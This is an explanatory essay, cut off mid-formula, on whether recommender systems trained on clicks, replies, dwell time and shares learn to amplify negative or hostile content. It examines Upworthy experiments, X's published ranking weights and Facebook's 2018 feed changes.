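# How Systems Trained on Engagement Learn to Exploit Negativity and Threat Sensitivity

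## The argument and what it assumes

Recommender systems are programs that choose which posts, videos, articles or products a person sees, and in what order. They produce the feeds on Facebook, TikTok and YouTube and the suggestions on Netflix and Amazon. Engineers train most of them on records of what people clicked, watched, liked, shared or answered. Critics often argue that any system trained this way will learn to serve threatening, hostile or upsetting material, because people attend to it even when they do not want it. They now say something similar about chatbots that developers tune on users' ratings. The argument depends on several claims about people and software, some better supported than others.

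### How a recommender differs from a feed in order of time

The simplest feed is reverse-chronological. It shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first, and needs no prediction. Researchers often use it as a baseline, and say that a ranked feed amplifies some kind of content when it shows more of it than the baseline would.

The problem with chronological order is that there are too many posts to read. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* (2025) puts Twitter's output at roughly 400 million new posts a day, from around 42 million daily users who each read a few hundred. Even the accounts a person follows can produce more than that person reads, so the order of posts determines much of what people see. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds, a figure that the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan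 cites in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023).

A recommender orders posts by predicting how each user will react to them. After the platform has removed illegal material, the system narrows the remaining posts to a few hundred candidates and estimates how likely the user is to react to each one. Narayanan reduces this estimate to how similar users responded to similar posts. The system then sorts the candidates by the estimate, with some adjustments (for example, adding variety so that one prolific friend does not fill the screen), and inserts advertisements.

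Nothing in this procedure refers to fear or anger. Social media companies have hired hundreds of psychologists, but according to Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, their expertise is useful for designing the apps, while the ranking algorithms mostly look for patterns in behaviour. The essay gives the example of online advertisements that show earwax or toenail fungus. Click rates are so low that the ad system treats a disgusting ad as a success if one viewer in a thousand clicks on it out of morbid curiosity, and it does not count the viewers who recoiled and left the page. Critics who say that algorithms "exploit" a weakness do not necessarily mean that anyone intended it.

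### Terms

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engagement | An action a user takes on an item | Tapping the heart under a friend's holiday photo |
| Dwell time | How long a user stays on an item | Forty seconds on a recipe video before scrolling on |
| Retention | Whether users keep coming back | Opening the same app again the next morning |
| Attention signal | Behaviour showing that an item held or provoked a user, without showing approval | Stopping at a photo of a car crash |
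| Approval signal | An act or answer by which a user endorses an item | A thumbs-up for the video that helped fix a tap |
| Revealed preference | What an observer infers that a person wants from what the person does | "You watch celebrity gossip every night, so you must want it" |
| Stated preference | What a person says he or she wants when asked | The same viewer telling a survey "less gossip, please" |
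| Proxy | A measurable quantity that someone optimizes in place of the real goal | Grading essays by their length |

The definition of engagement comes from Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, which grew out of a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. It is deliberately broad and includes downvotes and angry replies, so the distinction between attention and approval is important here. Social Media Today reported a warning from Bill Ready, the chief executive of Pinterest, that careless ranking can surface the "car crash we can't look away from". The distinction is not perfectly clear. Cunningham and colleagues note that a like on a picture of a singer at an awards show could be for the singer, the ceremony or the dress.

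Platforms use engagement as a proxy because they cannot directly use their actual goals to choose which post to show. A company wants people to return and see advertisements for years, but it has no good way to measure how a single post affects that. It can measure clicks and likes immediately, for every post. The drawback is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once someone makes it the target.

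### The argument in five steps

1. People on average give more attention to negative or threatening items than to comparable positive ones. This tendency is called negativity bias.
2. The platform's logs record that attention, as clicks, seconds of viewing and replies.
3. A model that engineers fit to the logs learns which items draw attention, and so learns that negative ones do.
4. The system ranks items by the model's predictions, and so selects more of the negative ones.
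5. What people then see differs from what they would want on reflection.

The middle of the argument, from the logs to the ranking, is ordinary machine learning and leaves little to dispute. Narayanan reports that users engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts on most platforms, and only a little over 5% even on TikTok. He points out in the same essay that the systems are imprecise about individuals but accurate in the aggregate, and aggregate data would reveal a tendency that many people share.

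In *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, Lerman (2026) makes a stronger claim about the learning step. Lerman argues that quick emotional reactions are easier to predict than considered judgements because they are more frequent and more alike from person to person, so a system judged by its predictions will rely on them. This is plausible, but Lerman proposes it as a framework, not as an experimental result. The main argument does not depend on this claim. If negative items draw more attention, a competent model will learn this whether or not the reactions were quick.

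That leaves the two claims about people, at the beginning and the end.

### Negative words and clicks

The best-known experimental support for negativity bias online comes from Upworthy, an American site famous for clickbait. Its editors tested several headlines for the same story by showing them to different visitors at random. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues analysed 12,448 of these tests, covering more than 53,000 headlines, in *Negativity drives online news consumption* (2023). In a headline of average length, about fifteen words, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%.

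Those percentages are relative. The average click rate was 1.39%, so one more negative word means about 142 clicks per 10,000 showings instead of 139. Headline length had a larger effect than negativity. One standard deviation more length raised the odds of a click by about 4%, compared with 1.5% for one standard deviation more negative words. A ranking model trained on these clicks would therefore have learned to rank long headlines higher before it learned to do the same for negative ones.

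The finding has held up well in reanalysis. Matias (2024), one of the researchers who published the Upworthy archive, reported that 22% of its tests might not have been properly randomized, probably because a server cache had shown everyone the same headline until the cache expired. Robertson and colleagues reran their analysis without those tests and got nearly identical results. Reiss and Roggenkamp (2025), in *A Comment on "Negativity Drives Online News Consumption"*, reproduced the effects of both negativity and positivity, but when they replaced the original word lists with language models that judged each headline's tone, only the effect of negativity remained.

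The detailed results, though, fit poorly with an argument about threat. Words expressing fear lowered clicks, words expressing sadness raised them, and words expressing anger had no clear effect. Robertson and colleagues had predicted that all three would raise clicks. They suggest that fear and anger may matter more for sharing, which is public, than for clicking, which is private.

Upworthy's readers may also differ from other news readers. The preprint *Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online* pooled more than 150,000 headline tests from 398 news platforms and found no average effect of negative wording, though the effect varied widely between platforms. In its experiments, readers looking for credible information suspected manipulation behind negative language and engaged less, while for readers seeking enjoyment the same language could add to the appeal. Noh and Soroka (2025), in *Negativity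 Biases Online*, tracked the selections of roughly 25,000 users of the news app SmartNews over six months and found lasting differences between individuals in how strongly they favoured negative stories.

The argument can still hold if the average effect of negativity on engagement is zero, because recommenders personalise what they show. If some readers respond to negativity and others avoid it, a model that learns each reader's habits can show more of it to the first group and less to the second. But the opening premise must then be limited to some audiences and some kinds of behaviour, rather than people in general.

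### What people want on reflection

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) explains why the last step is the hardest to establish. A feed may be full of angry posts because the user followed angry people, or because the user prefers the angrier posts from those people and would pick them out by hand if they could. The system is exploiting a bias only if the user would have chosen differently. Comparing the feed with a reverse-chronological one addresses the first explanation, since both can draw on the same followed accounts, but it cannot separate preference from exploitation. That requires asking users, so Milli and colleagues asked 806 Twitter users, tweet by tweet, whether they wanted to be shown tweets like that one.

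Answers of this kind can also be questioned. Economists have traditionally trusted what people choose over what they say, because what people say may not predict what they do, or may reflect what they think the questioner wants to hear. Attention to bad news is also often sensible. Someone who stops scrolling to read a flood warning has shown a negativity bias in the technical sense, but would surely endorse having stopped an hour later.

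Still, there is industry testimony that the gap exists. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, wrote in 2018 that people engage more with content the closer it comes to breaking the rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". Cunningham and colleagues quote the remark among their evidence that engagement and quality can diverge.

### Four conditions

For the conclusion to hold of any system whatever, four things would have to be true everywhere:

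1. The pool of available items contains negative or threatening material.
2. The signal that the system optimizes rises with that material.
3. Nothing else in the objective counts against it.
4. Users neither leave nor learn to ignore it.

A small formula shows how the first three fit together. Let *n* stand for how negative an item is, and let the system score each item as

score = (*c* − *q*) × *n* + *r*

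where *c* is how much the predicted engagement rises with negativity, *q* is any penalty that the designers attach to negativity, and *r* is everything else that makes the item attractive, taken to be unrelated to *n*. Sorting by this score favours negative items only if *n* varies within the pool and *c* is larger than *q*. A penalty smaller than *c* weakens the tilt without removing it. Time enters through *c*, which falls if users grow tired of the material, and through the users themselves, who produce no engagement once they have gone.

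The pool rarely lacks negative material, and people may add more of it even without ranking. The Harvard Gazette (2026) describes a study of more than 2 billion Reddit comments in which the psychologist Joshua Conrad Jackson and colleagues found that both threads and whole communities grew more negative over time. They attribute part of this to the wish to stand out, since there is little to add once somebody has said that a film was good, but there are many different things to dislike about it. A negative feed therefore does not prove that the ranking algorithm favors negative posts.

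Whether engagement rises with negativity depends on which signal is measured. At Upworthy, a system trained on clicks would, other things equal, have ranked fearful headlines lower. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) found that the posts people liked and reposted on X fitted their stated values fairly well, while the posts they replied to fitted much less. A system that gives more weight to replies will therefore learn different things from the same users than one that gives more weight to likes.

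The third condition fails on most large platforms, at least in part. These platforms rank items with value models, formulas that combine predicted user actions into one score. The formulas usually include quality terms, which raise or lower an item's score for properties such as clickbait or informativeness, regardless of who is viewing it. Participants in the workshop behind Cunningham and colleagues' paper reported that most platforms give these terms substantial weight. Writing in Lawfare, a group with two decades of experience working at and studying large platforms also rejects the idea that the companies care only about engagement.

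Part of that quarrel is over the word "maximize". Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four things a company might be maximizing: the score that orders the feed, the results of a one- or two-week test before a launch, a team's goal over six to twelve months, and the headline number for the whole company, such as daily active users. A company can truthfully say that it aims at retention while its feed sorts posts mainly by predicted engagement.

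There are signs that bad news loses its pull on users. The preprint *The Paradox of Negative News* reports an experiment in which people scrolling through a realistic feed were at first more likely to engage with negative stories, but this advantage faded after a few seconds, and interest in positive stories held up better. People give up an app over months, not seconds, so the experiment is more relevant to boredom than to whether users leave.

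### A strong claim and a weaker one

The strong claim is that any system trained on engagement will end up serving what alarms or angers people. Lerman comes close to this claim by calling the mismatch structural. William Brady and colleagues also come close when they write, as quoted by Milli and colleagues, that content algorithms "systematically exploit human social-learning biases". The weaker claim is that training on engagement tends to push systems in that direction, but designers can offset this by choosing other signals or adding quality terms.

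One clear counterexample refutes the strong claim, and the tests on 398 news platforms probably contain several. Where negative wording leaves clicks unchanged or reduces them, training on clicks does not reward a ranker for favouring it. The weaker claim could still be true, but supporting it requires measuring how large the tilt is, on which signal, and what would be lost by correcting it. Many of the practitioners at the workshop said they had found negative correlations between quality scores and predicted engagement, which they described as large but not present everywhere. They used "quality" to cover spam and nudity as well as toxicity, so they were reporting a pull towards poor content in general, of which threatening content is only a part.

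## How a ranking system turns reactions into a feed

X, formerly Twitter, has published parts of the code behind its "For You" feed since 2023, so its system is the easiest large one to follow. When a user opens the app, the system collects a few thousand candidate posts, scores them, keeps the best 50 and shows 35. These figures come from JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk through the code that X released in August 2026. The 15 spare posts replace any that fail a final visibility check.

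Some candidate posts come from accounts the user follows. Others come from a search across the whole site. One model converts the user's history into a list of numbers, another converts each post into its own list, and the system picks the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters drop duplicates, posts the user has already seen, and posts from accounts the user has blocked.

A ranking model then predicts what the user would do with each post that is left. The documentation that X released with its code in January 2026 lists fifteen possible actions, including liking, replying, following the author, pressing "not interested" and reporting the post. By August, JOPR counted about sixty predictions, one of them the number of seconds the user would spend looking. The system combines the predictions into a single number:

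score = Σ *w*(*a*) × *P*(*a*)

Here *P*(*a*) is the predicted probability that this user takes action *a* on this post, *w*(*a*) is the weight of that action, and Σ sums over all the actions. This is the core of a value model. The ranking model learns the probabilities from past behaviour, but people at the company choose the weights. Cunningham and colleagues describe the core of other platforms' rankings the same way, and add that the full version often has hundreds more terms.

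X adjusts the scores before it sorts the posts. An author's second post keeps 62.5% of its score and the third keeps 43.75%. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75%. Another step separates posts that resemble each other, and the software that places advertisements may move posts again. The user then likes a post, replies to it or scrolls past it. The system logs the reaction, and the logs become training data for later versions of the model.

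### A calm post and a hostile one

Suppose the model has scored two posts for the same user. It gives the calm post a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, and the hostile post a 4% chance of a like and a 5% chance of a reply. (The numbers are invented.) If a like has a weight of 1, the order depends on the weight of a reply:

| Post | *P*(like) | *P*(reply) | Score at reply weight 1 | At 1.5 | At 10 |
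| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calm | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.115 | 0.20 |
| Hostile | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.115 | 0.54 |

The hostile post has 0.06 fewer expected likes than the calm one and 0.04 more expected replies. It therefore ranks higher once a reply counts for more than 0.06 / 0.04 = 1.5 likes. At a weight of 10 it scores much higher, even though the user is two and a half times as likely to like the calm post.

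In the earlier formula, *c* is the rise in predicted engagement with negativity. It is the sum of each action's weight multiplied by the change in that action's probability as posts become more negative. Users determine the changes in probability and the company sets the weights, so *c* can be positive or negative for the same users, depending on the weights.

The model can predict which posts will draw replies without recognising hostility. During training, it estimates the probability of a reply, compares the estimate with what the user did, and adjusts its internal numbers to reduce the error. If posts by a certain author, or posts popular with a certain group of users, have drawn many replies, the model will predict many replies to similar posts. It could do this without processing their text. X's January 2026 documentation describes a model that determines relevance from the user's record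 of likes, replies and shares, with no hand-written rules about content.

The model also doesn't need information about why people reply. In 2018 the publisher BuzzFeed posted a list called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which drew 16,000 comments on Facebook. In many of them, people attacked BuzzFeed for writing the list or argued with each other about race. A formula that rewards comments regardless of their content counts all 16,000 in the post's favour.

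### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, used that post to complain to Facebook about how it had ranked its News Feed since January 2018. The change that month was meant to promote "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, between friends and family. Hagey and Horwitz used internal documents to report on the change in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, published in The Wall Street Journal. Facebook measured success with a point system. A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned 5, and a significant comment, message or reshare earned 30. Facebook then applied multipliers based on how closely the two people were connected.

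A ranking formula that used the same values, 1 for a like and 30 for a reply, would give the calm post in the example a score of 0.40 and the hostile one 1.54.

Facebook said publicly that it made the change for users' well-being. Mark Zuckerberg cited research suggesting that passive viewing, especially of video, was less good for people than interacting with others, and he predicted that time on the site would fall. The internal documents also show a commercial reason. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook. Tests in August 2018 suggested that the change had worked commercially. Time spent fell, as predicted, but comments declined more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved.

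The same documents contain evidence of harm. Facebook's researchers found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". In repeated surveys in the summer of 2018, many users said their feeds had got worse. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Peretti and the parties had an interest in blaming the algorithm (BuzzFeed's traffic fell 13% in the first half of 2018), but Facebook's data scientists, who didn't have that motive, reached a similar conclusion. They also found that the change had a benefit, because posts from close connections were more trustworthy and users found them more meaningful.

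One term in the formula, "downstream MSI", raised a post's score if Facebook predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. A user could therefore see a post partly because strangers were likely to argue about it later. Facebook reduced this term for civic and health information in the spring of 2020, after tests showed that doing so curbed false content. Zuckerberg was reluctant to extend the reduction to other subjects if it lowered engagement.

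In 2021 Facebook stopped giving any weight to predicted comments and shares when ranking political posts. Cunningham and colleagues report that two other platforms at their workshop also ranked civic and health content differently from other content. These companies had concluded that a single set of weights did not suit every subject.

### The weight of an angry face

In 2016, Facebook added emoji reactions to the like button, which let users register anger with one tap. *How Facebook Fills the Feed* summarizes The Washington Post's 2021 analysis of leaked documents on how Facebook weighted those reactions. According to the Post, Facebook began counting every emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes in 2017. It lowered the weight to four likes in 2018 and further in 2020, and in September 2020 it set the weight of the angry face to zero.

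By then, the company's data scientists had found that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. After the cut to zero, the Post reported, they found that users saw less misinformation and disturbing content, and that activity on the site did not fall.

The result is evidence against the idea that a platform must reward anger to keep its users, but it is limited because Facebook removed only one signal. An enraging post could still rank higher because of the comments it was likely to attract.

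### Did the 2018 change polarize people?

Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2025), in *Ranking for Engagement*, model how such a change could affect politics and provide some data. In the model, a news item's popularity is its number of clicks plus a weight, η, times its number of "highlights" (likes and shares). People highlight only items close to their own views, and people with extreme views do so more readily. Raising η therefore moves extreme items up the ranking, even if no one is angry, and everyone is more likely to click on them there.

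They then used surveys from Italy and the United States, taken before and after the 2018 change, to compare people who relied on the internet, and Facebook in particular, for political information with people who did not. The online group became more likely to report extreme positions and showed more affective polarization, which is dislike of the other political side.

This comparison is weaker than an experiment. People who get their political information online differ from people who do not, and anything else that affected the two groups differently from 2018 onwards would produce the same pattern. Besides raising η, Facebook's change gave reactions from people who were not the user's friends a multiplier of only 0.3 to 0.5, which made feeds more personal. The surveys cannot separate the two effects.

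Experiments that altered individual users' Facebook feeds before the 2020 US election found no significant effect on political attitudes. Germano and colleagues reply that those experiments lasted only three months and changed the feeds of a small share of users, whereas the 2018 change reached everyone, including the people who write the posts. Their explanation is reasonable, but it makes their own finding hard to test by experiment.

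### The weights in X's code

Twitter's 2023 release included the ranking formula and a table of weights. A like had a weight of 0.5 and a reply 13.5, according to *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*. CSMaP's *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* listed a weight of 75 for a reply that the post's author then engaged with. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* argued that the large weight on negative feedback was welcome because it lets users improve a feed by pressing "not interested". It also reported that Twitter had already changed the table once since releasing it.

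The January 2026 code had the same basic formula but no values for the weights. X had replaced its hand-built features with a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern chatbots, and said it had removed "most heuristics". Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* argues that the new version is less transparent than it appears, because any bias towards particular content would now be in the trained model and not visible in the code.

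X published the values in August 2026. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, lists them, and some can be set beside those of 2023. (The 2023 figure for a report comes from helloai, in *X Just Open Sourced Its Algorithm*.)

| Predicted action | 2023 | August 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

Copying a post's link had the largest positive weight among the common actions in August, at 20. Selecting "Not interested" had a weight of −43.2, blocking the author −31.2, and muting the author −58.8. When the user and the author of an original post follow each other, the reply weight rises from 5 to 20.

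Each weight multiplies the probability that this particular viewer will react in a given way, such as by reporting the post, not the number of such reactions the post has received. X added a comment to the code to explain this after people divided the report weight by the like weight (234 / 0.5) and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X puts the average probability of a report at less than a thousandth of the probability of a like. At exactly a thousandth, the report term would cancel a little under half of the like term.

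The negative weights can cancel a hostile post's advantage. With August's weights, the calm post in the example scores 0.10 and the hostile post 0.27, but the hostile post loses its lead if it also raises the predicted chance of "not interested" by 0.4 percentage points. Whether X's formula favours hostile posts therefore depends on how often people who are provoked into replying, or who scroll past, also reject the post, which can't be determined from the code alone.

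X has kept changing the weights. Mick's *X AI Algorithm Update*, a user's reading of the code from early December 2026, lists 0.708 for a like and −55.72 for "not interested". Mick also found labels for posts that fish for replies. X says a labelled post earns nothing for its predicted replies, but Mick could not confirm that the rule is active because one switch is missing from the public code.

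X has written another rule, which it calls "negativity", but left it switched off. The rule would cut the score of a stranger's post by 70% if the post had more than 7 reposts per 100 likes or unusually many clicks on links. So X's engineers have at least considered treating a high ratio of reposts to likes as a warning sign, even though the formula otherwise rewards a repost more than a like.

Several commenters on Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* pointed out that outsiders cannot check whether X runs the code it published.

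### Four levels of objective

None of these weights is a company's final goal. The four levels of objective that Cunningham and colleagues distinguish differ in what the company measures and in how soon it learns the result:

| Level | Typical measure | When the company learns the result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company goal | Daily active users, revenue | Continuously, for the whole platform |
| Holdout goal | Difference in daily users or quality between people with and without a team's changes | After 6 to 12 months |
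| Launch test | Difference in clicks, views or quality | After 1 to 2 weeks |
| Ranking formula | Predicted actions on one post | Before the user sees the post |

A company's long-term goal can differ from the measure it uses to judge individual changes. Facebook accepted a fall in time spent on the site to keep people using it in the long term. It adopted MSI, a measure of interactions, partly for the same reason, but the measure then became a test that other changes had to pass. When the integrity team proposed reducing the boost for long reshare chains, Zuckerberg said, according to an internal memo, that Facebook would not launch the change if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

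Ideally, a company would choose the ranking weights that keep the most users. Cunningham and colleagues explain that this is hard because each set of weights needs a large, long experiment, so a company can try only a few. Past data are plentiful, but users who comment a lot differ from those who don't in ways that also affect whether they stay, so it is difficult to isolate the effect of commenting.

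Companies therefore rely partly on general lessons. One lesson workshop participants reported is that actions requiring effort, such as writing a long comment or reposting with text, tend to predict retention better than easy ones. This gives a company a legitimate reason to weight comments heavily, even if it doesn't want to promote arguments. But a rule designed to find posts people care about can also boost posts that provoke them into writing long, furious comments.

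### Retraining on the results

The probabilities change over time because a platform keeps updating its model with reactions to posts that earlier versions of the model selected. The model therefore has plenty of data about what it already shows and little about what it does not. According to Antipov, X's code, for example, counts negative reactions towards ranking only if the post appeared in the person's home feed, so a group that opens a post from a chat link and reports it together should have much less effect.

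*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies the loop on one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has more than 400 million daily users. In spring 2022, the platform ran a week-long campaign of short videos in which 28 celebrities told viewers that it was late and they should sleep. For a random 10% of users, the platform added a small bonus to these videos' scores between 1 and 5 a.m. The bonus stopped once a user had received one of the videos, in a feed that averages about 400 videos a day.

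The campaign backfired. In a sample of 200,000 users, those assigned to the bonus spent 14.75% more time on the app late at night than the control group, and 2.18% more time overall. Only about 18% of the bonus group had received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group. The effects outlasted the bonus, which ended after a week. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week afterwards, and overall use stayed nearly 1% higher for six weeks before the difference faded.

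Luo and colleagues' explanation is that the system had underestimated some users' interest in celebrity videos and rarely showed them any, so it could not correct its estimate. The reminder supplied the missing evidence, and the next update of the model used it. The feeds did change after the campaign, mostly towards categories popular with celebrity fans. Games, for instance, rose from 3.92% of recommended videos to about 4.07%.

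Because the platform assigned users at random, the campaign almost certainly caused the lasting increase. The evidence that retraining was the reason is less direct, since the researchers infer it from the pattern of recommendations. The shifts in the feeds were small, and celebrity videos gained less than games did. People who stayed up later during the campaign may also have kept the habit, and night-time viewing may include more games. Luo and colleagues argue that the effects of persuasion or novelty would have faded sooner and would not have changed so many categories. Their argument makes retraining plausible but does not rule out a change in the users.

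If they are right, the loop can strengthen a taste that the system detects by chance, and it can also leave a taste undetected. A model that seldom shows someone hostile posts has little data on how that person would react to them. Some systems collect such data deliberately. X, for example, occasionally lifts a little-seen post from a small account to around fifteenth place in the feed and uses the reactions to judge whether to show it more widely. The kind of material that benefits depends on what people respond to. On the Chinese platform, current affairs and news lost about 1.3% of their share of recommendations in the eight weeks after the campaign.

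## Which human biases each signal rewards

Negativity is one of many properties that a ranking model can learn from its data. A model trained on replies will favour disagreement if people reply most often to posts they disagree with, and a model trained on likes will favour flattery if people like posts that flatter them. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) describes a general difficulty with using predicted clicks to identify preferences, which is that people can click mindlessly. The size and direction of the error depend on which action the system predicts.

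### Clicks, and posts close to the line

Users click on a headline before reading the article, so a click reflects what the headline led them to expect. A headline that withholds the interesting fact can therefore get clicks even when the article disappoints. Click logs alone don't show whether readers were satisfied.

Clicks are usually said to reward curiosity and alarm. The evidence on alarm is mixed, since fearful words lowered clicks at Upworthy. The evidence on curiosity includes a November 2018 note by Mark Zuckerberg, which Facebook (2020) later sent to Dutch officials. Zuckerberg wrote that people consistently told the company that clickbait and misinformation made its services worse, even though they engaged with both.

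In the same note, Zuckerberg wrote that people engage more with content close to breaking the rules, even when they say they dislike it. He wrote that this pattern held wherever Facebook drew the line between permitted and prohibited content, and in almost every category. Photos close to nudity got more engagement, as did offensive posts that did not meet the definition of hate speech.

Zuckerberg concluded that stricter rules would not solve the problem, because the same pattern would appear at the new line. Facebook instead trained models to detect borderline posts and reduced their distribution more the closer they came to the line. This quality term was designed to remove the reward for provocation.

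Zuckerberg had little reason to invent a flaw in Facebook's main signal. But in the note he gives no figures and doesn't specify which actions rose or how staff asked people what they liked. An average can also combine responses from people who enjoyed the material and people who disliked it. The pattern covers revealing photos as well as offensive posts, so it is not specific to threats.

### Dwell time

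Dwell time rewards posts that make people stop scrolling. Lin, Pennycook and Epstein (2022), in *Quantifying attention via dwell time and engagement in a social media browsing environment*, divide attention into two stages, staying on a post and then deciding whether to engage with it. In their online experiment, people dwelt more on sensational posts than on credible ones, but favoured credible posts when deciding what to engage with. A ranker trained on these people's dwell time would therefore learn to promote sensational posts, while one trained on their deliberate engagement would learn to promote credible ones.

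People spend time on posts for reasons other than shock. Long or confusing posts take longer to read. Dwell time can also reflect real value, as when someone spends twenty minutes on a careful article about a relative's illness. A system needs information beyond dwell time to tell these cases apart.

X counts some of this time. By Mick's reading of the code in early December 2026, the prediction that a user will open a post and stay for at least ten seconds has a weight of 0.385, a little over half that of a like. Bookmarking a post has a weight of zero, although a person who bookmarks something presumably wants to see it again.

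### Likes, reposts and replies on X

Epstein and colleagues made the most direct comparison of signals in a study of 715 active X users in the United States in September and October 2024. They used quotas for ethnicity, gender and party to make the sample resemble the population. Each participant installed a browser extension that collected posts from the ranked "For You" feed and the "Following" feed, which contains posts by accounts the user follows.

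The participants also described their own values, using a psychological scale of 19 basic values such as tradition, caring and societal security. The team tuned a language model on human ratings and used it to score how strongly each post expressed each value. They could then check whether the algorithm, when choosing among posts from accounts a user followed, tended to promote that user's values.

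The algorithm most strongly promoted posts expressing "conservation" values, which include tradition, obedience to rules and security (coefficient 0.133, where zero means no promotion). It slightly promoted posts expressing openness to change (0.034). It demoted posts about personal success and power (−0.036) and posts about caring for other people and nature (−0.054).

Epstein and colleagues used a rank correlation to compare these patterns with people's own values. A correlation of 1 means that two lists put the 19 values in the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means opposite orders. The values in posts from followed accounts had an average correlation of 0.302 with users' own values, with no difference between the parties. The values that the algorithm promoted had a correlation of −0.150 (95% confidence interval −0.169 to −0.132). People had chosen accounts that matched their values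 moderately well, but the algorithm tended to favor those accounts' less closely matching posts.

The users' own actions differed in how well they matched their values:

| Correlation with the user's values | Democrats | Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Posts they reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Posts they liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |
| Posts the algorithm promoted | −0.229 | −0.041 |

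Participants noticed the partisan difference but underestimated the mismatch. The values they thought the algorithm promoted correlated with their own values at 0.162 among Republicans and 0.031 among Democrats, both higher than the measured correlations.

A preregistered replication again found a negative correlation for Democrats (−0.199), but a small positive one for Republicans (0.037). There is therefore good evidence that X's ranking worked against the values of Democratic users, but weak evidence that it did so for Republicans.

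Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies explain much of the pattern. Replies made up only 6.8% of the participants' engagement, but Twitter's 2023 code gave a predicted reply 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If all the other actions had been likes, replies would have supplied about two-thirds of the weighted total. If Democrats often reply to argue, the model would learn to show them more posts to argue with. They would reply to some of those posts, and their replies would reinforce the pattern in the next version of the model.

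This explanation is plausible, but the data behind it are limited. The team recorded engagement for only 24 hours, and its analysis of individual behaviour used 961 actions by 149 people. If 6.8% of those actions were replies, there were only about 65 replies across two parties and 19 values. The study was also observational, and Epstein and colleagues call for a causal test.

The partisan gap could have other causes. If Republicans hold conservation values more strongly on average, an algorithm that promoted those values equally to everyone would suit them better, even if it had learned nothing from Democrats' arguments. Ziv Epstein told 404 Media that X might have more right-wing content (*X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026).

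The study also measured values rather than anger. A calm post about crime and a furious one could both score highly on societal security. The word "ragebait" in the press coverage therefore goes beyond what the study measured. So does the statement in Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. About 93% of the engagement was likes and reposts, which mostly went to posts that matched people's values.

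### X's response

X did not answer 404 Media's request for comment, and Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* noted that the company had not formally responded. But Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, replied publicly on August 18, 2026, "This is no longer true." Bier wrote that the model's reply predictions had been the largest cause of ragebait in people's feeds, and that staff knew angry replies led people to see more of it. Bier said that in July X had given the reply prediction a "15x boost" for posts by friends, and that this reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude.

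The study could not test whether angry replies led to more enraging posts, but Bier, who had seen X's internal results, confirmed that they did. The claimed improvement is harder to assess because Bier gave no data and did not define ragebait.

The size of the boost is also unclear. X's August weights made a reply between mutual followers worth only four times an ordinary one, although the difference is 15 points. Replies to strangers' posts still counted ten times as much as likes. Moon (2026), in *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*, reported a mid-July change that ranked people's replies higher in their friends' comment sections. That may be a separate change, since it affects the order of comments under a post.

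Giving more weight to replies to friends seems sensible. Friends sometimes argue, but a reply to a friend is more likely to be conversation, and less likely to be an argument, than a reply to a stranger.

### Shares and group identity

Reposts matched people's values better than any other action in the X study. Reposts are public and give followers some idea of where a person stands, so it makes sense that people repost material that expresses their values. A system trained on reposts would learn to favour such material.

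A post can express its sharer's values and still be hostile, for example by mocking the other party. Epstein and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden whose title states its conclusion, *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*. Facebook's own researchers had found toxic and violent content unusually common among reshares. A repost is a better sign of approval than a reply, but the user may be approving of an attack on somebody else.

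Private sharing may work differently, because there is no audience to impress. X's formula scores private and public sharing separately. Mick lists 5 points for sending a post to a friend by direct message, while X's August weights listed 1 for a public repost.

### Fast and slow choices

Psychologists often distinguish automatic decisions, which people make quickly and with little thought, from deliberate ones. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, argue that algorithms trained on automatic behaviour will absorb more bias. They studied favouritism towards people's own social group, which they represent with a simple formula:

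P(choose) = logistic(*u* × (1 − *b* × *g*))

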